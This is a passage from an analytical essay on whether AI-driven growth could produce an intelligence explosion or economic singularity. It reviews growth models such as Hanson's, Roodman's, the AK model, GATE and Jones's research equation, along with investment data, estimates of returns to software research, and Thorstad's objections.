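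Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) models two million years of estimated world output as a series of exponentials, one each for hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew roughly a hundred times faster than the one before. In the terms of the previous section, p stays at 1 and k occasionally jumps. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson counted four such jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about two million, farming about ten thousand and industry about two hundred. He judged from their spacing that the next was perhaps already due and would be "substantially overdue in a century". The transition would take a few years at most, and the economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, would then double every week to every month.

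That forecast is also unresolved, and will be for a long time. Four jumps give only three intervals, which is very little data for estimating a date. The predicted speed is uncertain too. Hanson earlier estimated a doubling time of a month to a year, but in the later forecast a month was the slowest doubling time.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, returned to hyperbolic growth but added random shocks. Roodman modelled world output since 10,000 BCE with a power law in which the shocks accumulate, so repeated simulations give a range of dates instead of one. The median date for infinite output was 2047, though Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out. That date is more than twenty years away, but recent growth casts some doubt on the curve. Hyperbolic growth requires the percentage rate to keep rising,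 and the world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s.

### Hanson's trends and Yudkowsky's causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about whether long-run fits of this kind should guide expectations. Hanson relies on what psychologists call the outside view. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping. Planners who know every detail of a project likewise tend to be more optimistic, and less accurate, than outsiders who have seen similar projects. Hanson thinks detailed stories about self-improving machines have the same weakness, since errors accumulate with each step of the reasoning. He would rather ask how often growth has sped up before, and by how much.

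Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. In the decades before the 1970s, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. That pattern held while the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation and adjusted to it, and the relationship shifted. In 1976 Robert Lucas made the general point that an observed regularity may not survive a change in the behaviour that produces it, so economists have to model the behaviour itself to predict the effect of such a change.

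Yudkowsky argues that chips improved at the regular pace of Moore's law because human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, solved a series of increasingly difficult problems. If the engineers become programs that run on those chips, the pace should change, as it does in Chalmers's speed explosion. Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law continued on the same trend even after a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought this was backwards. The trend would stay the same only if the problems got harder at exactly the rate at which the engineers got better, and he saw no reason to expect that coincidence.

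Yudkowsky's extreme case is a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human one and completes a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd to predict that such minds would still need eighteen months to design the next chip just because human engineers did. But Yudkowsky acknowledges that building and testing chips takes time that faster thinking doesn't remove, so the example doesn't give a new figure.

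The best answer on Hanson's side is that nobody can measure what Yudkowsky wants to model. Anyone can count the transistors on a chip, but researchers have to infer how hard the next design problem is or how much knowledge engineers have accumulated, and many different curves for these quantities would fit the same history while implying different futures. Hanson argues that people should test new concepts on familiar matters, where mistakes show up, before relying on them for something as remote as an intelligence explosion. When Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economic model left out better-designed minds, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out doesn't mean treating it as negligible, and that every model has to leave out something important.

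Yudkowsky's best answer is that the outside view works when the new case resembles the old ones, as this year's Christmas shopping resembles last year's. For an event without close precedents, the forecaster has to choose the comparison, and the choice largely determines the result. Kurzweil compares the singularity with Moore's law, and Hanson compares it with the arrival of farming and industry. Yudkowsky also cites an online commenter who put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true. All three take the outside view, but it gives them no way to decide which comparison is right. People with rival causal models can at least look for evidence about the causes.

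Hanson and Yudkowsky each criticize the other's method more convincingly than they defend their own. Yudkowsky admits that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and that his own prediction that progress would be much faster than Hanson's extrapolations was only vague and qualitative. If he is right, past trends are a poor guide to the date, but his argument doesn't provide a better guide.

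### What the population case supports

The population forecast is the only one of these cases in which the predicted date has passed and the result is clear, and at first sight it favours Yudkowsky. The forecast drew on two thousand years of data and was accurate for thirty years, but its date was still wrong because growth depended on how many children people had, and that changed. Testing the fit alone gave little warning of this. Surveys of family size would have given more, since fertility was falling for decades before the population dropped below the curve.

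Von Foerster and his colleagues supported their extrapolation with a causal account, in which larger populations cooperate better and so grow faster. The account was incomplete, and a causal model can fail because of a single unexamined assumption. Yudkowsky expects a change in the researchers to push progress above the old trend, whereas the change in family size pushed population below its trend. The break Yakovenko identifies in 1700, however, was upward. The history of population therefore shows that growth laws can change in either direction, and it gives no reason to assume that an AI trend will bend one way rather than the other.

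One failed date also doesn't show that hyperbolic growth is impossible for AI. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *1960* (2019) that more people once led to better technology, which led to more people, and that this loop broke when better technology stopped increasing the population. AI might restore the loop, because a developer can turn money into researchers by running more copies of a program, without waiting for people to grow up. Alexander's version therefore depends on whether better technology produces more money, and whether that money produces more AI researchers.

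## Can AI investment keep growing by reinvesting what it earns?

Alexander describes a loop in which technology makes money and the money buys more AI researchers. This is a form of capital accumulation, where an economy invests part of its output in machines and buildings that then help produce more output. Whether this can keep growth going depends on how much output each extra machine adds.

### From Solow's model to the AK model

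In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, output depends on capital and labour. If the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less than the one before, much as a second laptop helps an office worker less than the first. Economists often assume that output rises with roughly the cube root of capital, so doubling capital raises output by only about 26 per cent.

An economy with a fixed workforce might invest 20 per cent of its output each year and lose 5 per cent of its capital to wear. When capital is 1, output is also 1. The economy invests 0.20 and loses 0.05, so its capital grows by 15 per cent. When capital is 8, output is only 2. Investment and wear are then both 0.40, so all the investment goes on replacements and growth stops. If the economy invested a larger share, growth would stop at a higher level of capital. In Solow's model, output per worker can only keep growing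 if technology keeps improving.

The AK model is named after its equation, Y = AK, where Y is output, K is capital and A is the output from each unit of capital. (K is the reinvested stock, which the earlier growth equation called A.) If A is 1, the same economy also starts by growing 15 per cent a year, but it never slows down, so it doubles about every five years. Growth is exponential because returns to reinvestment are constant.

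Full automation would move an economy from the first model to the second. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, treats automation as capital taking over tasks that only workers could do before. In Solow's model, each extra machine adds less output than the last because there aren't enough workers to go with it. Once machines can do every task, doubling the number of machines also doubles the workforce, so output doubles too.

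If technology keeps improving after that, growth is super-exponential. Suppose A rises by 2 per cent a year in the example. Output at first grows by about 17 per cent a year. Better technology adds 2 percentage points and investment adds 20, while wear subtracts 5. After 35 years A has doubled, so each unit of investment buys twice the productive capacity, and output grows by about 37 per cent a year. The growth rate keeps rising without limit, but output is finite on every date.

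Aghion and colleagues show that automating research as well can produce a true singularity, in which output reaches infinity at a finite date. In their equation, new ideas appear at a rate of K × A^φ, where K is capital, A is the stock of existing ideas, and φ measures how much those ideas help in finding new ones. More capital produces ideas faster, and more ideas raise the output that pays for capital. Any φ above zero would lead to a singularity.

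Whether partial automation is enough depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is exactly 1, automating half the tasks in both production and research can produce a singularity in Aghion and colleagues' model, provided that ideas help research and raise output strongly enough. If it is below 1, which they consider the natural case, the remaining human tasks hold back the whole economy. In one of their simulations, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Automation approaches 100 per cent, but growth settles at a steady exponential rate instead of exploding, and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income.

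### Research sectors that help one another

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, whose simulation reached a singularity within six years, apply this reasoning to a network of research sectors. Discoveries in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Better software might help engineers design chips, for example, and better chips could run more AI researchers working on software. But ideas within each sector get harder to find, so progress slows unless research effort grows.

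Davidson and colleagues find that automating research can offset diminishing returns through two feedback loops. The technological loop runs directly between the research sectors. The economic loop runs through the wider economy, where better technology raises output and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns.

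A simplified example with one sector shows how the condition works. Suppose the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort, but each 1 per cent improvement in technology raises the effort needed to sustain the same growth rate by 1.2 per cent. The technological loop supplies 1 per cent more effort, which isn't enough by itself. Technology initially doubles once a year. The table shows what happens when the economic loop adds different amounts of effort.

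| Extra effort from the economic loop | Extra effort from both loops | Growth exponent (p) | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.9 | none |
| 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.1 | after 14.4 years |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.3 | after 4.8 years |

Neither loop could cause an explosion alone in any of these cases. A fairly small change in the weaker loop determines whether there is a singularity, and another small change brings it forward by almost ten years.

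In the simulation that gives six years, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors. They calibrate the model to trends in AI progress. The six-year result depends on how fast progress is at the start as well as on the strength of the loops.

As with Chalmers's speed explosion, the model doesn't give a calendar date, because it assumes the automation and a forecaster has to get the date of that automation from another source. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The simulation is therefore better evidence that an explosion is possible than of when it would happen.

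### GATE's forecast for 2025

The research organisation Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a model that includes the decision of how much to invest in AI. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, which let AI systems automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of that output is reinvested in AI. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that maximises the value of people's consumption over time. The model assumes that every task can eventually be automated with enough computing power and innovation.

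The planner invests more than 10 per cent of world output well before AI produces much of value. During automation, the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of about 3 per cent a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. They then added three frictions: AI companies capture only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and displaced workers don't move to other tasks. The economy still grew by 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks.

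Under GATE's default settings, the optimal level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 per cent of world output. The four largest American investors spent about $410 billion on capital projects that year, around a sixtieth as much. Adding the first two of the three frictions lowered the model's figure only to about 15 per cent of world output. Potlogea and Ho suggest the world may be investing too little, but they admit they can't fully explain the gap and that the model could be wrong in ways investors can see. They also call its default forecast of 23 per cent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

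The model leaves out improvements in technologies other than AI. *GATE* (2025) says that including them would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle because future consumption would have no limit. One of the main routes to a singularity was therefore excluded partly to keep the mathematics manageable. A software intelligence explosion is also practically impossible in the model, since it would require the whole economy to grow by roughly 1,000 per cent a year.

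Epoch AI describes GATE's outputs as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. The warning seems right, since GATE's investment figure for the first year was far from actual spending. GATE shows that a fairly standard economic model can produce very fast growth once AI can replace labour, but its dates deserve little weight.

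### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If investment in AI were starting to produce explosive growth, it should eventually show up in national statistics. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six signs to look for:

- capital can readily replace labour
- productivity growth is rising
- capital receives a rising share of income
- the ratio of capital to output is rising, perhaps at an accelerating rate
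- information technology makes up a rising share of capital
- more productivity growth goes unrecorded in the standard accounts

Nordhaus concluded at the time that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve related indicators, and its 1 July 2026 update reports "no decisive evidence of transformation". Six indicators are neutral, including the growth of output and productivity. Four give mild evidence, including real interest rates and electricity generation. Two give strong evidence, namely capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets.

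The strong ratings are less impressive than they sound because the lab counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both shares were already rising before the recent AI boom, but the lab compares recent values with what it would expect if each trend had gone flat after 2010. The growth indicators are more informative about an explosion, and they haven't changed.

The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of the capital-output ratio because the ratio could move either way. A rush to build data centres would raise it at first. But in an AK economy, where output equals capital multiplied by the level of technology, A, the ratio is 1/A, so it falls as technology improves.

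Estimates of American productivity growth in 2025 differ. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the director of the Stanford lab, put it at about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from *The Economist* that ran in The Nightly, put it at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average. Even the higher estimate covers only one year, and an explosion would need the growth rate to keep rising.

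Data-centre construction also makes GDP harder to interpret. The Harvard economist Jason Furman, cited in The Nightly, attributed about 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on data centres and related capital. That spending is investment going into the reinvestment loop, so it doesn't show that AI has begun to raise output elsewhere. National statistics also can't rule out a software intelligence explosion, which could start inside a few companies long before it affected the wider economy.

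### How long spending can keep doubling

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* lists 2026 plans of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet and up to $145 billion at Meta. Adding the roughly $170 billion that Fortune reported in October for Microsoft brings the total to about $740 billion, roughly 80 per cent more than in 2025.

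*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) provides a longer series, compiled in June, that also includes the software company Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending by the five firms | Growth on the year before | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $226 billion | 51% | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 69% | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 98% | 2.4% |
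| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 44% | 3.4% |

The percentage growth rate rises every year up to 2026, so a forecaster could fit a super-exponential curve to these figures. The 2027 estimate breaks the pattern, but it is Wachter and Wachter's own projection, not guidance from the companies.

Spending can't grow at these rates for long. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion a year. If the four companies' spending doubled every year from $740 billion, it would pass a tenth of world output in 2030 and reach about $95 trillion in 2033, roughly matching world output after about seven years. Genewein and colleagues assume that hardware spending grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the four companies' spending would match world output in between five and six years, so a ten-year extrapolation of effective compute can't include this growth in spending for all ten years.

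The practical limit is much lower, because people also need food, housing and other goods. Once AI's share of output stops rising, AI investment can grow only as fast as output does. If the world economy is still growing by 3 per cent a year, AI investment would also grow by about 3 per cent. It could keep doubling every year only if world output did too, which would require AI to have already transformed most of the economy.

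### Whether AI pays for its own growth

Until spending reaches that ceiling, companies can also fund its growth with profits from advertising or retail, by borrowing, or by raising money from shareholders. A forecaster who assumes that AI's earnings alone fund investment needs to know how much each dollar of AI capital earns.

To double AI capital every year from earnings alone, its owners would have to earn $1.20 a year on each dollar of capital, after running costs, and reinvest all of it. This assumes that a fifth of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If they earned 30 cents per dollar and reinvested it all, the capital would grow by only 10 per cent a year.

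Microsoft's AI business was bringing in about $37 billion a year in 2026, according to the news summary service Particle News. Wachter and Wachter put the company's capital spending in the 2024 and 2025 financial years at $109 billion. That is about 34 cents of annual revenue per dollar of spending, before electricity, staff and other costs. The comparison is rough, since some of the $109 billion went on things other than AI, but Microsoft has also spent far more since. Its AI revenue alone is probably far too low to double its AI investment every year.

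Alphabet's accounts also show how much the expansion depends on money from other sources. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, turned negative in the second quarter of that year, for the first time since its shares were listed in 2004. Alphabet announced a profit of $112 billion for the quarter, but Fortune noted in the same month that 69 per cent of it was unrealised gains on stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic. Alphabet can't spend those gains on data centres unless it sells the stakes. Its shares fell by about 7 per cent. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that spending plans could threaten the credit quality of several large AI investors.

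There is also good evidence that AI investment could keep growing by reinvesting what it earns. Revenue at Alphabet's cloud business grew by 82 per cent in a year, and customers have signed contracts for several hundred billion dollars of future work. But Alphabet's capital spending is set to more than double in 2026, from $91 billion to as much as $205 billion, so the gap between spending and revenue is still widening. Revenue will have to grow faster than spending for some time before AI can finance its own expansion.

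Wachter and Wachter use the spending to infer what the companies expect. They calculate that the planned investment makes sense if the productivity of the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. Allowing for further jumps of the same size, they get between 5 and 58 percentage points of extra cumulative GDP growth by 2030. The method assumes that the companies are right about their returns, but investors in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when spending peaked at about 1.5 per cent of American GDP, were badly wrong about theirs.

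### Electricity and chips

Money also buys less computing power when suppliers can't expand quickly. Amazon raised its 2026 budget from $200 billion to $220 billion, citing rising memory prices. If higher prices account for the whole increase, Amazon is spending 10 per cent more for the same equipment. The increase would appear as growth in a curve fitted to spending, but it wouldn't add any computing power for AI research.

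Electricity supply is growing much more slowly than spending. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030. Enlit World gives the agency's figure for 2025 as about 485 terawatt-hours, so consumption would take almost five years to double. The agency says slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more data-centre capacity than the grids can now support.

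Computing power can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work with the same energy. The projection also assumes current government policies, and companies with enough money might get around some of the delays. So these shortages are more likely to slow the growth of computing power than to stop it at a particular level.

A ceiling on investment wouldn't prevent a software intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no new chips, but it could delay one considerably. Developers have relied on rapidly growing computing power to build the systems that might automate AI research. If they haven't automated it by the early 2030s, when spending can no longer grow much faster than the world economy, the remaining progress would have to come mostly from better chips and algorithms. A date based on today's growth in computing power would then probably be too early.

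## Do the returns to AI research diminish too fast for self-sustaining growth?

Even if AI spending stops outgrowing the economy, progress could still accelerate through better software, as AI systems do more of the research that improves them. But research tends to get harder as a field advances, so progress accelerates only if the research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the added difficulty. Many recent models of a software intelligence explosion describe this relationship with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth.

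### Jones's equation

The equation is

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the amount added to it per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ measures how much progress increases when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. Ord calls this the stepping-on-toes effect.

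β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls the fishing-out effect. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role clearer:

growth rate of A = δL^λ/A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled.

Growth stays exponential only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. When A stands for software efficiency, λ/β is the returns to software research, r. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time research effort doubles. Effort here can mean either this year's work or all the work so far, because both double equally often under exponential growth.

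### When AI systems are the researchers

Jones's researchers are people, and better software doesn't directly produce more of them. Ord shows what changes when AI systems do all the research. The amount of research labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λA^(1−β) = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

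If C stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and this is the growth law dA/dt = kA^p with

p = 1 + λ − β

Better software raises the exponent by λ, because it enlarges the workforce, and lowers it by β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and when r is below 1, it gradually slows. (Ord writes r for the exponent called p here, so the symbols in the two literatures are easy to mix up.)

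Forethought illustrates this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. In the model, efficiency reaches infinity after eight months. If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take two, three and four and a half months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is about 1.7 in the first and 0.63 in the second.

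An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of fast progress. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and at that pace the same gain would take about two and a half years. Some people would call this an intelligence explosion, although it isn't self-sustaining.

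### How fast ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They measure research productivity by dividing a field's growth rate by the number of researchers who produce it. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but sustaining that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2017 working-paper version, they found that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Research productivity was also falling in more than 85 per cent of the companies they examined.

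They then estimated β for several fields, assuming that λ is 1, so that r is 1/β.

| Field | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density (Moore's law) | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Company sales over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| American economy | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn yields | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 |

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the highest r. Bloom and colleagues explain that chipmakers increased their research so quickly that they used up the easier ideas sooner. That research also produced much faster progress, about 35 per cent a year compared with 1.5 per cent for economy-wide productivity. Falling research productivity therefore shows that β is above zero, but not that r is below 1.

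The table gives no strong reason to expect r for software to be either above or below 1. r is well above 1 if software research is like chip research, but below 1 if it is like most other research. Forethought thinks software may be fairly close to hardware, for which it cites r estimates of 5 to 7.

These figures also depend on what researchers count. The number of transistors along one edge of a chip grows half as fast as the number per unit of area, so counting along the edge would give an r of 2.5 instead of 5 for the same research history. For a software intelligence explosion, the relevant quantity is how much research a given set of chips can do. Nobody has a long record of that, so researchers instead measure how efficiently software performs fixed tasks.

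### Estimates for software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes four ways to estimate r. The simplest is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, which works if both have grown steadily. The others fit Jones's equation to the whole series, and two of them allow for random jumps in progress. When data are scarce, a researcher can start with a range of plausible values and update it on the evidence.

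Epoch AI's case studies include computer chess and other kinds of software. According to Forethought, Epoch AI's central estimate of the returns to research in computer vision is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. In that estimate, research effort is the number of researchers in the field.

Forethought also roughly estimated r for algorithms in general. Their efficiency at large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year over several decades, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4, which Forethought says to take with an "especially large grain of salt".

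Forethought's overall best guess for r is between 1 and 4. It starts from the efficiency estimates and raises them, perhaps doubling them for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps doubling them again for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are judgements, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold.

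Ho and Whitfill made two kinds of estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate was highest for language models, but the ranges were wide and overlapped.

Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. Research input grew about 3.2-fold a year if computing power is weighted at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. The efficiency of training language models grew about threefold a year, so r is about 0.96. This estimate includes growth in computing power. They note that if the stock of chips were fixed, one common form of the model would cut their estimates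 to a third, putting all of them below 1.

Li and colleagues quote the values that Chan and colleagues use in the supplement to their September 2026 warning. The central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. The growth exponent p is also 1.39, but the two match only because β is so close to 1.

| Source | Software | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess engines | Effort in the field | 0.8 |
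| | Linear programming | Effort in the field | 1.1 |
| | Computer vision | Researchers | 1.4 |
| | Reinforcement learning | Effort in the field | 1.6 |
| | Solvers for logic problems | Effort in the field | 3.5 |
| Forethought | Algorithms in general | Jobs and degrees | about 4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | about 0.96 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI software | Research labour | 1.39 |

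Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for acceleration. But they are much less independent than one would assume from the number of rows. Ho worked on both Epoch AI studies, Forethought relies heavily on Epoch AI's figures, and, according to Li and colleagues, Chan and colleagues build on the estimates by Ho and Whitfill.

### How much weight the estimates can bear

Jones's equation has three unknown constants, so Erdil and colleagues need efficiency figures for at least four dates, and more if progress is noisy. Modern AI has a short history, and a single breakthrough can dominate a data series. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish, for example, jumped in 2020 when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues found that seemingly small differences in how they modelled such randomness substantially changed their estimates of λ, β and r.

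Researchers also disagree about how fast efficiency has grown. Forethought cites two analyses of the efficiency of training image-recognition systems. OpenAI found that it doubled every 16 months, while Epoch AI, looking at a slightly longer period, found that it doubled every 9 months. For the same growth in research effort, the shorter doubling time would make r almost 80 per cent higher.

The OpenAI calculation is just as sensitive. With the growth in staff and computing power that Ho and Whitfill use, r is above 1 if training efficiency doubles in less than about 7.2 months. Epoch AI estimates a doubling time of about 8 months for language models, with a 95 per cent range from 5 to 14 months. Across that range, r falls from about 1.4 to 0.5. So the uncertainty in this one measurement leaves open whether growth would accelerate, even if everything else in the calculation is right.

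Research effort may be harder to measure than efficiency. Language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work in computer vision, but a count of papers on language misses that work. Counting only OpenAI's staff and computers also misses the academic research OpenAI has drawn on. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

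Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain the data better than the assumption that effort makes no difference to progress. They report that in many cases no measure passes this test. This means that the data often contain very little information about λ, not that research is useless.

Chan and colleagues use a λ of 1.40, which is suspiciously high. It implies that twice as many researchers working at once make about 2.6 times as much progress, so each one becomes more productive as the group grows. Economists usually assume the opposite. Ord gives λ as at most 1, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same limit in its model. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. A λ above 1 is possible, since bigger groups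 can specialise. But it could also appear because computing power was growing alongside the number of researchers, and progress that came from the computers was wrongly attributed to the researchers.

The choice of λ matters most when the workforce jumps. Chan and colleagues' estimate of twenty million AI researchers is roughly ten thousand times the number of people now doing the work. With λ at 0.5, ten thousand times as many researchers would make progress 100 times as fast. With λ at 1, they would make progress 10,000 times as fast, and with λ at 1.40, about 400,000 times. Nobody has observed research at close to that scale. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's equation has no hard limit on parallel work, so enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. They mention that an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell fixes this but is harder to estimate. Forethought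 guesses that millions of AI researchers might initially shorten the doubling time from six months to one or two, a much smaller speedup than the equation implies.

Returns could also be worse during an explosion than they were in the past. Forethought notes that each increase in computing power may have given researchers new easy ideas, by letting them try algorithms that only work at the new scale. With the stock of chips fixed, that supply of ideas would stop, so the historical r would be too high for the explosion even if it was measured correctly.

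The evidence doesn't settle whether returns to AI research diminish too fast for self-sustaining growth. An r somewhat above 1 is plausible if computing power keeps growing, but with a fixed stock of chips, values above and below 1 are both easy to defend.

### Why r doesn't give a date

Even an exact value of r would only settle whether growth accelerates. Since p − 1 equals λ − β, or β(r − 1), the time from full automation to the singularity is

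t* = 1/(β(r − 1)g)

where g is the growth rate of software efficiency when full automation begins. A forecaster therefore needs β and g as well as r. Li and colleagues use Chan and colleagues' values with a doubling time of 4.5 months, as an illustration and not a forecast, and get a singularity after about 17 months. The table keeps r and the doubling time the same but lowers λ and β together.

| λ | β | r | p | Time to singularity |
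|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 23 months |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 1.14 | 47 months |

If efficiency instead doubles every nine months at the start, all three times also double. They are measured from the date of full automation, which the equation doesn't give.

Past data are also less informative about β than about r. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, dividing one growth rate by the other gives r, but every row of the table fits that history equally well. To tell the rows apart, researchers would need data from periods when effort sped up or slowed down sharply and efficiency responded.

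### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad doubts that returns can stay high enough for long enough. For the sake of argument, he accepts that general intelligence is a meaningful concept and that AI systems may come close to human intelligence. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence will grow exponentially or faster until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He doesn't call such growth impossible, but he gives five reasons to think the claim needs much stronger support than anyone has provided.

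He first argues that such growth is extraordinary, so it has a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence, and a few suggestive considerations can't raise it much. The modellers can reply that they need only a smaller claim. Ord argues that a growth law can be useful even if it holds only over a limited range, and an explosion that compresses a few years of progress into months need not produce minds as far above ours as ours are above those of mice. That is a good reply for anyone forecasting rapid progress, but it doesn't help someone who wants to infer vastly superhuman intelligence from the same curve, since r would have to stay above 1 over a much longer range than anyone has measured.

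Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. For example, American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that replacing human researchers with AI systems wouldn't help, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. He also argues that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement.

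Models based on Jones's equation already include this decline as β. Thorstad acknowledges that some modellers include it, and cites Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson considers diminishing returns among many other objections and still finds explosive growth plausible, although he finds stagnation highly plausible too. The decline compounds over many rounds, but so does the growth of the workforce, and r indicates which compounds faster. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, has an r of about 5 by Bloom and colleagues' figures. Thorstad's evidence therefore establishes that β is above zero, which the modellers accept, but not that it exceeds λ.

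He makes a related but more damaging criticism of Chalmers, whose comparison between Turing and an average person comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. The estimates of r for computer vision could have the same problem, because they come from roughly the first decade of modern deep learning. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity for two groups of cancers rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so an estimate of returns made there in 1985 would have been too optimistic. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, but has no evidence about how soon.

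Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can limit the whole process. If researchers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast. Davidson and colleagues reply that their result still holds if automation keeps reaching the remaining tasks quickly enough. Even with a tenfold limit, research could speed up enough for an intelligence explosion, though not for a singularity.

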